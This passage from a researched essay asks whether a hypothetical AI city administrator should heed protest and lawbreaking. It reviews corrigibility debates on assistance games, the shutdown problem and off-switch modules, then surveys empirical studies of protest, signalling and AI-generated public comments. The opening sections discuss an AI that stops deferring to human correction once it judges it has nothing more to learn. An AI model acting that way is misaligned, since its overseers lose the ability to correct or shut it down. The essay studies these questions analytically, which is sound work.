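*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes Russell's replies and Yudkowsky's answers to them. Russell says that a machine could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. With a broad prior, it would stay cautious and keep asking. He adds that even if the prior left out the true goal, a goal that gave people 99.9% of what they wanted would probably serve them far better than their own efforts. Yudkowsky answers that every rule anyone now knows how to write would settle on something far from human values. He also says that the machine would stop asking once it expected to learn nothing more of use, possibly long before it was certain.

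The dispute depends on whether the machine could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. History gives Yudkowsky some support, because governments have often given no weight to the interests that mattered most. Russell's 99.9% is also less reassuring for minorities than it sounds, because in a city of 100,000, a loss of 0.1% of total welfare could mean that 100 people lose everything.

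*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) offers a more modest defence. When people urgently ask a machine to stop, that is a credible sign that something terrible may happen if it continues. A machine need not share all our values to respond to that sign. Thorstad's dog, for example, does not always do as he is told, but "he will not eat me". The argument is persuasive about catastrophes but helps the hostel residents less, because a machine that gave their liberty no weight would not treat a curfew on a few hundred people as a catastrophe.

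Another reply is to drop the assumption that what people want stays the same. The original assistance game treats the human's reward as fixed, but *Constructive Alignment* (2026) emphasises that people's preferences change as they interact with AI systems, and abolition shows that they also change without AI. If the administrator in the worked example allowed at least a 3% chance each year that a good policy had become a bad one, it would keep stopping for protests however many quiet years had passed. This simple change would keep the administrator listening for new answers to the questions on its list, though people would still need some procedure for adding a question.

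Making the administrator as unsure as possible would not work either, because it would never do useful things such as opening a clinic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that, past a certain point, more uncertainty makes a machine more willing to defer but less useful.

### Whose preferences count

The basic assistance game has only one human, but a city has many, and a policy that benefits most of them may harm others. Suppose the curfew is worth +0.1 to each of 99,500 residents, who feel a little safer, and −10 to each of the 500 people in the hostels. The total is 9,950 − 5,000 = +4,950. An administrator that knew everyone's preferences and added them up would keep the curfew and, by its own standard, would be right to ignore the protest. Uncertainty about what people want does not help the hostel residents if the administrator already knows their preferences and finds them outweighed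 by those of the other residents.

In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues extended the game to several people with different preferences. They note that impossibility theorems about voting apply, so people may gain by misleading the machine about what they want. People are less tempted to mislead it when doing so means acting against their own interests. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes many ways to combine conflicting judgments, and conditions under which common methods provably break reasonable rules. A council could choose among these methods, or give some interests a weight that no majority could outvote, but either would be a moral decision that the administrator's uncertainty would not settle.

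Some researchers would rather not rely on uncertainty. Carey recommends a small, separately verified module that shuts the system down on command even if the rest of its code is wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks deferring to humans, keeping the off switch available and telling the truth above the machine's task, so that no gain on the task could justify resisting a shutdown. This approach deals more directly with the fear that a machine will stop deferring, and a council would be wise to insist on something like it. But the hostel residents would not control the switch. An administrator that ran Birmingham in 1963 and always deferred to the people in charge would have obeyed the officials who wanted to stop King's march.

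## How much protest and lawbreaking have changed policy and opinion

The case for tolerating dissent relies heavily on history. Abolitionists, suffragists and civil rights campaigners broke rules, and their governments later changed policy, but this does not prove that one caused the other. Protests often start when opinion is already shifting, and a war or a close election can influence both. Social scientists have tried to isolate the effect of protest, and a few of their studies separate lawful protest from lawbreaking.

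### Black-led protest from 1960 to 1972

The political scientist Omar Wasow made one of the most detailed attempts to measure these effects in a 2020 study. Wasow combined records of Black-led protests with county election results, about 275,000 front-page headlines from seven newspapers, about 400,000 pages of congressional debate, and polls. A county counted as exposed if a protest took place within 100 miles of it in the two years before a presidential election. Wasow compared exposed counties with similar unexposed ones, focusing on counties where at least 90% of residents were white. The study used the Democratic vote share as a rough measure of support for civil rights, because the party's opponents courted white voters who resented the movement.

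The Democratic vote share rose by 1.6–2.5% near nonviolent protests but fell near violent ones, by 2.2–5.4 points in mostly white counties.

Protests do not break out at random, so Wasow used rainfall to estimate how violent protest affected voting. After the murder of Martin Luther King on 4 April 1968, 137 protests turned violent, nearly all within a week. Rain keeps people indoors, so Wasow compared places where it rained that week with places that stayed dry. This and simpler methods suggest that violent protest shifted 1.5–7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans. Rain earlier or later that April, when there were few protests, had no detectable effect on voting. Wasow also simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the April violence. Hubert Humphrey, a lead author of the Civil Rights Act, beat Richard Nixon in about three-quarters of the simulations.

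Few white voters saw a protest in person, so Wasow looks to newspaper coverage for an explanation. Peaceful pickets were dull, and one reporter said of a protest in Hattiesburg, Mississippi, that "blood and guts" were news. Police attacks on peaceful marchers made dramatic stories that were still mostly about rights, but when protesters used violence, the stories were about riots, however the police behaved. Organisers understood this and chose Birmingham and Selma partly because they expected the police chiefs there to lose their tempers. In Albany, Georgia, the police chief restrained his officers, and the bricks and bottles that some protesters threw made the front page instead. An AI administrator would not lose its temper. If it arrested marchers gently, or stopped them without touching them, they would not get the kind of coverage that police violence produced in Birmingham.

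The result about violence deserves more trust than the one about nonviolent protest, because only it is backed by the rainfall data. The result about nonviolent protest comes from comparing counties. *Do protests work?*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, rates it as low-quality evidence because organisers may have marched where white voters were already becoming more sympathetic. Rain falls on whole regions at once, so the 1968 estimate for violence also rests on fewer independent comparisons than the number of counties suggests. Other riots may have had different effects. Ryan Enos and colleagues found that the 1992 Los Angeles riot increased local support for spending on schools.

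Votes are also an imperfect measure of moral beliefs. Someone could have voted for Nixon because they feared crime and still have thought segregation was wrong. A 2018 study by Soumyajit Mazumder came closer to measuring beliefs. It found that white people in counties where civil rights protests had taken place were less racially resentful decades later and more likely to support affirmative action. But those counties may have differed from the others before the protests.

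Wasow sorted protests by whether the protesters were violent, not by whether they broke the law. The nonviolent group includes both the legal March on Washington and sit-ins that ended in arrests for trespass. The study therefore cannot show whether a government that allowed every peaceful march but prevented every sit-in would have lost anything.

### Lawful protest compared with lawbreaking

In 2015, Michael Biggs and Kenneth Andrews used data on 334 Southern cities to test whether the sit-ins helped desegregate lunch counters. They found that a sit-in greatly increased the chance that a city's counters would desegregate, even after they allowed for the local conditions that made sit-ins more likely. Sit-ins in nearby cities helped too. This is probably the best quantitative evidence that breaking a rule can end it, although it doesn't show that a lawful boycott of the same stores would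 have failed.

Student sit-ins won concessions more often in cities where Black customers had economic leverage. Store owners could lose money whatever the public thought of the students. An administrator that relied on polls would have expected the sit-ins to set integration back, since 57% of Americans told Gallup in 1961 that sit-ins and similar demonstrations would hurt the chances of integration in the South.

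*Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience in Germany* (Brehm and Gruhl, 2024) compared people who answered a national survey shortly before a climate protest with people who answered shortly after, using 17 protests and about 24,500 answers. The share of people concerned about climate change rose by 0.98 percentage points after school strikes and marches, and by 1.62 points after actions by groups that blocked coal mines and roads. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, and the second category includes some ordinary demonstrations and protest camps.

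Those results are evidence against the fear that lawbreaking turns the public away, at least for a cause that most people already supported. About 81% of Germans were concerned about climate change before the protests began. Protest had more effect when fewer people were already concerned, which is encouraging for dissenters, but the data don't include any cause with as little support as abolition had in 1770.

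Experiments have produced less favourable results. Commons Library's *Disruptive protest tactics* describes one set in which "extreme" tactics reduced support for animal rights, anti-Trump and anti-abortion movements. It also reports that disruption at the Grand National, a British horse race, worsened attitudes towards animals at first, but that attitudes had improved six months later. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* notes that studies that find a backlash often use different methods from those that find none. Participants in an experiment judge protesters immediately after reading about a blocked road, whereas a real campaign can go on for years.

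### How much an ordinary protest achieves

Researchers tend to study famous protests. Gethin and Pons (2024), in *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, instead started with nearly all American protests from 2017 to 2022 and identified 14 large waves, on subjects such as gun control, immigration and women's rights. Internet searches and tweets about each subject jumped and then usually fell back within two weeks. The protests had minimal effects on opinions, votes and legislation.

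The exception was the Black Lives Matter protests after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd in 2020. Support for the Democrats and legislative activity on race both rose. Gethin and Pons take this as a sign that "transgressive" protest, which breaks the usual rules, achieves more than orderly demonstrations, but one case out of 14 is weak evidence for that. In an earlier version, *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, they reported that the effects on opinion did not hold up in every statistical check, and that people may have been reacting to Floyd's death more than to the protests. The Women's March of 2017 drew over four million people and had no consistent effect on attitudes, so size doesn't explain the exception.

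*Do protests work?* is more optimistic. Its author, who discloses a donation to a group that organises protests, pooled three studies that used weather to estimate the effects of Earth Day in 1970, the conservative Tea Party rallies of 2009 and the 2017 Women's March. On average, these protests raised electoral support by about 1.6 percentage points, though the Earth Day study measured survey answers rather than votes. When the author added the violent protests of April 1968, the resulting average could easily have been due to chance. The author excluded a study of the 2020 protests because the weather in earlier weeks, before most of the protests, also seemed to predict votes. All three protests in the main estimate were essentially legal, so it provides little evidence about the effects of lawbreaking.

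Protest seems to be better at drawing politicians' attention than at changing voters' minds. In a 2016 study of six Western European countries, Rens Vliegenthart and colleagues found that protests led to more news coverage of an issue, which led members of parliament to raise it. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* cites research in which German legislators spoke more about climate policy after protests in their districts, and other research that links protest to American environmental laws. The fund pays for climate activism, so it has a reason to collect favourable studies.

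Public attention alone is not enough to pass laws. Brookings' *Protest changes policy when communities stay organized* describes an analysis of more than 1,700 bills on American policing. Some states passed nearly 80% of their police accountability bills and others less than 2%. More bills passed where local groups kept up pressure between protests, although such groups may also be stronger where legislators already sympathise with them.

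### Campaigns to bring down governments

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to topple a government, end an occupation or secede. Its best-known finding, and the best-known claim about peaceful resistance, is that nonviolent campaigns succeeded more than twice as often as violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference mainly to the number of participants, because more people will join a strike than an armed uprising, and a large crowd is more likely to include relatives and friends of the soldiers sent to stop it.

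The statistics have not held up well. A dataset can easily miss peaceful campaigns that fail early, because they may leave little trace, whereas failed insurgencies leave people dead. One critic listed 13 South American campaigns missing from the book's data. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak 2023) reran the book's main analysis, which had complete data on 134 campaigns, and found that adding a single failed nonviolent campaign usually made the result statistically insignificant.

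That test is somewhat harsh because the analysis holds the number of participants constant, and larger crowds are the main reason nonviolence is supposed to work. Without this adjustment, the result was more robust to campaigns missing from the data, but Dworschak found that other unmeasured differences between campaigns could still explain it. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) report that the book misstated some results and conclude that the data give no clear basis for a large nonviolent advantage, though they also found no evidence that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan issued a correction in April 2026. That August they wrote a paper, listed in Chenoweth's *Data Projects*, whose title describes the evidence for nonviolent resistance as "surprisingly strong".

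Chenoweth and Shay report in *Updating nonviolent campaigns* that the success rate of peaceful campaigns has declined since 2001. Minorities may also gain less from peaceful methods than majorities do. Devorah Manekin and Tamar Mitts found in 2022 that nonviolence worked less well for excluded ethnic groups, partly because onlookers see their protests as more violent. Dollbaum, Borbáth and Dollbaum reanalysed that study and confirmed the direction of the effects, but not their size.

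This research is only loosely relevant to moral progress, since a crowd can bring down a dictator without changing anyone's idea of justice. It also doesn't separate the effect of street protest from that of other tactics. Chenoweth said on PolicyCast, a Harvard Kennedy School podcast, that there is no evidence that nonviolent protests succeed on their own. Successful campaigns also used strikes, boycotts and other forms of noncooperation, much of which is illegal in a dictatorship. Strikers, clerks and soldiers who refused to cooperate would have less power over an AI administrator that did their work.

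### Economic change, war and party politics

Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, gave a very different account of abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that the West Indian sugar colonies had been declining since the American Revolution, and that British manufacturers, who wanted cheap sugar and free trade, no longer had a reason to protect the planters. He thought humanitarians helped end slavery but succeeded when they did because it was no longer profitable. Williams also credited the enslaved, whose revolts had convinced officials by 1833 that enslaved people would free themselves if Parliament did not free them.

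The American historian Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the decline came only after Parliament banned the slave trade. Around 1807 the West Indies accounted for at least as large a share of British trade as they had before the American Revolution. Drescher concluded that Britain had damaged a valuable business because its public demanded an end to the slave trade. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the campaign to suppress the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain nearly 2% of national income a year for sixty years.

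Williams still has defenders. David Ryden, for example, points out that a glut had driven sugar prices down by 1807, which made it easier to argue against shipping more enslaved workers to the colonies. But Drescher seems to have the stronger case on long-term decline. If Williams was right, an AI government with the fixed objective of maximising British income would have ended the slave trade around 1807 without any need for protest. It would have kept the trade if Drescher was right, because it would have correctly forecast that abolition would reduce that income.

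Parliamentary bargaining also helped bring about abolition. Kaufmann and Pape argue that a small group of evangelical members got the slave trade abolished because rival leaders needed their votes. Emancipation in 1833 followed the Reform Act of 1832, which gave more seats to towns where abolition was popular. In the Swing riots of 1830–31, farm labourers had smashed threshing machines and burned hayricks. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck, in a 2015 study of the act's origins, found that English constituencies with more riots nearby then elected more reformers. Violent lawbreaking seems to have helped reform here, apparently because voters feared something worse. The labourers had mostly wanted higher wages, and few of them got the vote.

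Dawn Teele (2018) found that American states were more likely to let women vote where parties competed closely and suffragists were well organised. Politicians who might lose had a reason to look for new voters, and a strong movement could promise to deliver them. Those state campaigns were mostly lawful, so they are better evidence for protecting organisation and speech than for tolerating arson.

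War gave governments further reasons to change. Lincoln's government needed Black soldiers, and women's work during the First World War gave British politicians who had opposed women's suffrage a respectable excuse to support it. Philip Klinkner and Rogers Smith argue in *The Unsteady March* (1999) that Black Americans made substantial gains only when three conditions coincided: a large war that required their help, an enemy that led American leaders to emphasise equality, and domestic protest strong enough to hold those leaders to their word. During the civil rights movement, the Cold War provided such an enemy.

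The civil rights laws also needed votes in Congress. Democrats had started to become the party of civil rights in the 1940s, well before the sit-ins. In June 1964 the Senate voted 71 to 29 to end the Southerners' filibuster, after the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, had negotiated changes to the bill. Protest may have made the bill urgent, but Dirksen's bargaining helps explain why it passed. On this reading, dissent mattered a great deal but seldom succeeded on its own. If an AI administrator tolerated marches but no parties competed for office, protesters would lack much of what made the civil rights marches effective.

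### Movements for bad causes

People who praise rule-breaking minorities usually have in mind abolitionists, suffragists and civil rights campaigners, whose movements won. Movements that were right but lost are harder to identify, because their societies may still think they were wrong. Other movements won and later looked mistaken. Carrie Nation smashed saloons in Kansas in the early 1900s as part of the temperance movement. The movement won a national ban on alcohol in 1920, but the country repealed it 13 years later.

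Segregationists broke rules too. After the Supreme Court ruled against segregated public schools in 1954, Senator Harry Byrd of Virginia called for "massive resistance", and 101 members of Congress signed a declaration against the decision. Virginia's governor closed several schools in 1958 to keep Black pupils out, and Prince Edward County ran no public schools from 1959 to 1964. Defenders of segregation were a minority nationally. Many were sincere, and they disagreed with others about the federal government's purpose. Ten years after the ruling, only about 1% of Black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children.

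Protest does not seem to work reliably better for good causes than for bad ones. The Tea Party rallies won votes for Republicans in roughly the same way that the Women's March won votes for female candidates, and where two opposed movements disagree, at most one can be right. *Do protests work?* also lists a study that found long-lasting Republican gains in counties where the Ku Klux Klan had been most active, although the study could not establish cause and effect.

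*Mass Mobilization in the Modern Era* (Dahl, Dahlum and colleagues, 2025) covers a broader set of 1,452 movements from 1789 to 2019, including some that wanted fewer rights for others. In Myanmar, for instance, nationalist monks mobilised more than 100,000 people against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Nonviolent movements tended to lead to more democracy after 1900 but not before, and nationalist and conservative ones did not have this effect. Many nationalist and conservative movements did not want more democracy, so the finding doesn't show that they failed or that peaceful protest favours better causes.

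Suppose 20 movements break Lowmere's laws over a century, and five of them are right. If tolerating their lawbreaking raises each movement's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, the city can expect, on average, 0.5 more good reforms and 1.5 more bad ones. Tolerance would then be worthwhile only if a good reform did more than three times as much good as a bad one did harm, or if lawbreaking helped the right movements more than the wrong ones. Nobody knows the real numbers, and a researcher would have to decide which movements were right before estimating them.

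The mistakes that dissent causes may well do less harm than the wrongs it helps to end. The slave trade lasted for centuries, while Prohibition lasted 13 years, partly because its opponents could organise and vote. A society that protects dissent can correct some of the mistakes that dissent causes. But massive resistance to school desegregation deprived a generation of Black children in Prince Edward County of years of schooling that later reforms could not restore.

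The history therefore strongly supports protecting lawful dissent, which contributed much to every successful case, but gives weaker support to tolerating lawbreaking in general. As Raz's argument implies, lawbreaking has a better claim to be tolerated when people have no effective lawful way to be heard. Southern segregationists had senators, governors and school boards representing them, whereas in Mississippi fewer than one in ten Black adults could vote in 1960. An administrator could apply that distinction without first deciding which side was right about school segregation, but it would have to recognise when a group lacked political power that the law formally gave it.

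## What protest tells a ruler that polls and complaints do not

A government with good polls and a busy complaint line may still need marches. A poll counts people and leaves out how much each of them has at stake. Suppose a policy in Lowmere benefits 90 residents by 1 each and harms ten others by 20 each. A poll of these 100 people would find 90% support, but the policy's net effect is 90 × 1 − 10 × 20 = −110.

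Pollsters can ask how strongly people feel, but a strong answer takes no more effort than a weak one. If residents knew that strong feelings moved policy, someone who lost a little could claim to have lost 20 times as much. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, adds that survey answers are unstable over time and vary with the wording and order of the questions, and that respondents gain nothing by being accurate.

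Protesting has a cost, so it can be a costly signal, which is an act that conveys information because someone who cared less would not find it worth the cost. Suppose a march costs each marcher 3 units in lost wages and the risk of arrest. A resident who gains 1 unit from the policy would not march to defend it, even if marching were certain to save it. A resident who loses 20 would march if doing so raised the chance of stopping the policy by more than 15 percentage points.

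How much the ruler learns depends on how much the protesters sacrifice. Ten people who each give up 3 to march have shown that they lose at least 30 in total from the policy, which is less than the 90 that everyone else gains. To prove that the policy does more harm than good, they would each have to give up more than 9, or give up 3 for a march that they thought had less than a one-in-three chance of working. This may be part of the reason that a year of walking to work in Montgomery was stronger evidence than an afternoon's march would have been. But if the sacrifice were less than 1, the policy's supporters might find it worthwhile to march too, and if it were more than 20, nobody would march. A phone call to Beijing's hotline is near the bottom of that range.

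Paying a high price proves that people care, but they can still be wrong, as the officials who closed Prince Edward County's schools were.

### Reading the size of a crowd

Lohmann (1993), in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, worked out what a leader can learn from turnout. In the model, people have private information about a policy and each decides whether acting against it is worth the effort, but the leader sees only how many people act.

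Some extremists protest regardless of what they know, because they want to push the leader their way. Others stay at home because they would do better if the leader remained ignorant. For example, a keen supporter of Lowmere's curfew who has watched it ruin a neighbour might keep quiet about the harm. Moderates who barely prefer one policy to the other also stay at home, because protesting isn't worth the trouble. Only the remaining moderates, who protest if their information is bad enough, tell the leader anything. The leader therefore subtracts the extremists from the turnout and changes the policy if the remaining number passes a threshold.

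Suppose the leader expects 2,000 people to march against almost anything, and will change course if 1,000 activist moderates protest. A march of 2,500 would not change the leader's mind, because the leader would count only 500 of them as moderates, but 1,500 marchers from a suburb that has never protested might be enough.

This makes sense for dissent about means but is awkward for dissent about ends. Frederick Douglass would have opposed slavery whatever the price of cotton, and someone who thinks a city has no right to confine innocent people will march whatever the latest crime figures are. A leader who wants to learn about crime would be right to discount that person's protest. But an administrator that applied the same rule to every protest would discount the people with the firmest moral objections, who may be nearly all of a movement's members in its early years.

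Lohmann's main example is Leipzig, in East Germany. The government had crushed a revolt of 500,000 people in 1953, and mass demonstrations were unheard of for the next 36 years. On 4 September 1989 about 1,200 people gathered at St Nicholas Church with banners calling for an open country, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*. From 25 September people marched every Monday until just before Christmas. About 70,000 came on 9 October, when many feared the police would shoot, and more than 300,000 came on 6 November, three days before the Berlin Wall fell.

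In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), Lohmann studied 42 of these demonstrations, which continued into 1991. She interprets them as a cascade in which each march made public some of what people had privately known about how bad the regime was. In her account, the regime could not survive once everyone knew, and the marches dwindled because they had little left to reveal. A government could have dismissed the first 1,200 marchers as the usual dissidents, but it could hardly dismiss 300,000 in a city of roughly half a million that way. Her interpretation fits the turnout well, but this is one case, and East Germans also knew that Hungary had opened its border and that Soviet troops were unlikely to intervene.

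The absence of protest is harder to interpret than a march. In her 1997 essay, Lohmann describes ten people who would each gain 1 if a regime fell, which happens if at least three of them revolt. Each person's cost of joining is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each joins if that cost is less than the chance that they will be decisive. Three patterns of behaviour are stable: nobody joins, each person joins with a probability of about 0.036, or each joins with a probability of about 0.28. The regime's chance of falling is zero in the first case, under half a percent in the second and about 57% in the third. The grievances are identical in all three, so a ruler who sees no protest cannot tell whether people are content or expect everyone else to stay at home.

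### When no crowd is large enough

*Public Protests and Policy Making* (Battaglini, 2017) showed that if each citizen's own information is too imprecise, a ruler learns nothing from protest, however many informed citizens there are. This is true even if their interests are close to the ruler's.

Suppose a reluctant ruler will drop a policy only if at least 60 of 100 citizens march. If a citizen has had no trouble with the policy, her choice to march still matters only when exactly 59 others march. If that many others have had trouble, the policy is probably bad despite her own experience, so she marches too. If everyone reasons this way, turnout no longer depends on how bad the policy is, and the ruler has no reason to pay attention to the march.

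Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini (2020), in *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests*, give a condition for this failure. Let r be the chance that one citizen's information points the right way. Let V be what the ruler gains by changing a bad policy, divided by what it loses by changing a good one, and let W be the same ratio for citizens. If the policy is equally likely to be good or bad, and citizens decide separately, protest conveys nothing when

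V / W < ((1 − r) / r)²

When r is 0.51, protest fails if W is more than about 1.08 times V. The threshold rises to 2.25 times V when r is 0.6 and 81 times V when r is 0.9.

The problem arises because the ruler remains free to ignore the crowd. If a ruler could promise to change policy when turnout reached a fixed number, the protest would be something like an election, and large protests would then be effective. An AI administrator might have an advantage because its builders could write such a promise into its code and publish it. But that promise would also have bound it to obey the anti-Catholic crowd of June 1780.

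Few people calculate as carefully as the citizen in the model, so Battaglini and colleagues ran experiments in a laboratory and online. A computer chose either a gold jar, with 60 gold balls and 40 silver ones, or a silver jar, with the reverse. Each citizen saw one ball and could send a message against guessing silver. A policy maker who saw only the number of messages then guessed the jar. In the high-conflict version, a correct guess of gold paid citizens $18 and policy makers $1, while a correct guess of silver paid citizens $1 and policy makers $8. In theory, these payoffs should have made the messages useless to policy makers.

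In laboratory groups of five, 83% of citizens who saw a gold ball sent the message, as did 35% of those who saw a silver one. With less conflict, the figures were 89% and 15%. People were more honest than the theory predicted, but conflict made their messages noisier, and policy makers paid less attention to them. Having 50 citizens instead of five did not significantly improve the decisions. Letting citizens see the balls of the others in their group of five did help, because they then tended to follow the group's majority. Policy makers made significantly better choices online, but the improvement in the laboratory could have been due to chance.

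If this carries over to politics, a government that silences opponents by stopping people from sharing what they know also loses information. But the experiment, like the model, assumes that citizens and ruler would agree if they knew which jar it was. The hostel residents and Lowmere's administrator already agree on the facts about the curfew. Protest could inform the administrator about what to aim for only if the administrator were unsure of its goal, as in the assistance games.

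### People who hide what they think

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In a 1991 article on the East European revolutions, he imagined a society of ten people who will each oppose the government openly once enough others do. One will protest alone, two will join once 20% of the society openly opposes the government, and the others need 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. Only the first person protests, and opposition stays at 10% because nobody else will join at that level.

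Suppose one of the people who needed 20% opposition to join has an unpleasant encounter with an official and now needs only 10%. That person joins, which raises opposition to 20% and brings in the next, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. A poll the day before would have shown 10% opposition in either society, and a larger poll would only have given the same misleading figure more precisely.

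East Germany's official count in May 1989 gave the government's candidates almost 99% of the vote. In a survey that Kuran cites, taken a few months after the Wall fell, about three-quarters of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise. People usually exaggerate how much they foresaw, so this is fairly good evidence that most were surprised. *Wenn Du gehst, geh ich auch!*, a simulation of how mass movements begin, suggests that societies with less mobility systematically underestimate the potential for change.

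Kuran's theory is better at explaining such surprises than at predicting them, because nobody can observe people's thresholds in advance. The theory also applies to protest. Once a movement is popular, some people march because their neighbours would notice if they did not.

### What complete data would still leave out

People who praise the government in public often complain about it at home, so an AI administrator with access to everyone's messages, purchases and movements might detect much of the discontent they hide. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, opened letters and tapped telephones, and in 1989 it reported widespread discontent to the leadership.

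Such an administrator could also estimate how strongly people object without waiting for a protest. If a hostel resident turns down a night job that pays 30% more, or pays extra rent to live somewhere the curfew doesn't apply, the lost pay or extra rent is a rough measure of what the curfew costs that resident. As with a costly signal, people show what they care about by what they give up. Nobody has to go to jail, and the administrator can also count people too timid to protest.

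There is little direct evidence on how well this would work. The nearest is from the labour market. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied Freelancer.com, where people bid for coding jobs, using records from before AI could write their applications. It estimated that workers' observable characteristics, such as their reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Tailoring an application to the job took effort, and how closely it fitted had a correlation of 0.55 with ability. A freelancing site has far less information about people than Lowmere's administrator might, and the study measured ability rather than grievances. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a file on someone can replace what they would choose to show.

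Moral beliefs are harder to infer than private losses. In 1785 a Londoner who thought slavery wicked and another who had never considered it might have bought the same amount of sugar. Their purchases differed only when the boycott gave the first a way to act on that belief. Someone who lives nowhere near a hostel loses nothing from Lowmere's curfew but may still think it a disgrace without changing their daily behaviour.

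The administrator could look for such opinions in people's messages. But people risk little by making a remark to a friend, so the remark does not show what they would give up for the opinion, and people who know that the government reads their messages will choose their words accordingly. If the administrator were willing to pry, it could probably infer much of what protest reveals about private losses, but it would be worse at inferring convictions. In Lowmere, the formula would not take convictions into account even if the administrator inferred them perfectly.

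Protest also informs people other than the ruler. The Stasi's reports went to a handful of officials, but the marches showed people in Leipzig how many others agreed with them. An administrator could know exactly what 300,000 people thought while each of them still believed that few others shared their view.

### People who cannot protest

Marching might bring an expected harm of 3 to a student and 50 to a migrant without papers, because the police could deport her. If a policy harms each of them by 20, only the student will march. A ruler who knew how much each group risked by marching could correct for the difference, for instance by treating one protester from the migrants' hostels as evidence that many more people there object. This correction fails when nobody from a group marches, because people who risk a harm of 50 stay at home whether the policy harms them by 20 or not at all.

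Prisoners, young children, people with advanced dementia, many people in care homes and anyone who cannot leave a sick relative have little or no ability to protest. People who have not been born yet have none. In the 1780s enslaved people in the Caribbean had to rely on Britons to petition Parliament for them. For such people, data on suffering may be much better than protest. An administrator that noticed bedsores and weight loss in a care home would learn something it would not learn from a demonstration.

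Kelly Hickler, a planner quoted in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, says online comments have widened participation to people with caring duties, disabilities or shift work. They did so by reducing the effort needed to take part, and AI has since reduced it much further.

### Petitions and comments written by AI

Officials could once assume that someone had spent an evening writing the letter they received. Generative AI may weaken all three qualities that, according to *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), make a signal seem costly: it is hard to fake, other people can verify it, and the sender sacrifices something.

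In June 2025 the air quality agency for greater Los Angeles voted 7–5 against a rule to discourage gas heaters, although it had expected the rule to prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. According to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, opponents had sent the agency more than 20,000 comments through CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. Most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than half a dozen comments. Staff contacted about 175 of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three said they knew nothing about the messages.

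That headline goes further than the evidence. Nobody outside the company knows how it used AI, and five replies are too few to show how many comments were fake. About 40 local governments also opposed the rule, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. But the board could not tell whether the 20,000 people had written the comments or how many of them cared, which is a serious problem even if the comments changed no votes.

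In 2017 bots sent an American regulator more than a million comments against net neutrality rules. The Brennan Center notes that officials noticed only because hundreds of thousands of the comments were so alike. Language models can now word each fake comment differently.

AI tools have also made honest objections easier to write. A British couple who had spent hundreds of hours opposing plans for a mosque near their home built Objector, a service that scans a planning application and writes the objection letter in minutes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) cites it as a warning. The time the couple spent on their own campaign showed how strongly they felt, but a letter produced in minutes does not show how strongly a customer feels.

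Making petitions easier to write does not always lead more people to write them. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, studied the petition site Change.org, which gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool 11 weeks before those in Australia. By comparing the countries, they estimated that the tool made the typical petition about 50% longer and made petitions more alike. Independent raters thought petitions written with access to the tool were better written and more persuasive. But these petitions were no more likely to attract signatures or comments, and no more people wrote petitions.

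Before the writing tool arrived on Change.org, well-written petitions were more likely to succeed. Afterwards that link weakened or even reversed. Readers may have stopped taking polish as a sign of commitment, or people who had put in less work may have done less to promote their petitions. Petitions did not flood the site, but the tool dates from 2023 and Change.org doesn't reward volume, so this is little evidence of what a well-funded lobbying campaign would do.

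Galdin and Silbert found that, before language models were common, a noticeably better-tailored application improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26. Afterwards that advantage fell sharply. In their simulation with no written signals, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Employers still benefited very slightly, because they paid lower wages. A government might similarly benefit from comments it can no longer interpret, since it would have an excuse to ignore them. People with serious grievances would lose out, because they could no longer distinguish themselves from everyone else.

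California state senator Christopher Cabaldon told Planning Magazine that public comment needs "some friction, some effort" for officials to tell what matters to people. His bill became law on 30 September 2026. Under the text published in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), an AI system does not count as a member of the public, and nobody may knowingly use AI to pretend that a person contacted an agency. People can still use AI for their own comments if they send about as many as an ordinary person would. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require federal agencies to adopt policies on computer-generated and mass comments.

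The California law deals better with forged letters than with how easy AI makes it to produce letters, because 20,000 real people could each approve one AI-written letter without breaking any rule. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, objected that officials would have to investigate commenters to find out who was human. Californians may comment at local meetings under an alias, and people who fear their government have good reason to do so.

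As writing loses its value as a signal, acts that AI cannot perform for people should matter more. About 250 people attended the Los Angeles meeting in person or online. Those who came in person had at least given up part of a day, and someone who accepts arrest gives up more. An administrator that wanted to know how strongly people felt would therefore have more reason than before to watch protests, and less reason to read an honest email from a carer who could not leave the house.

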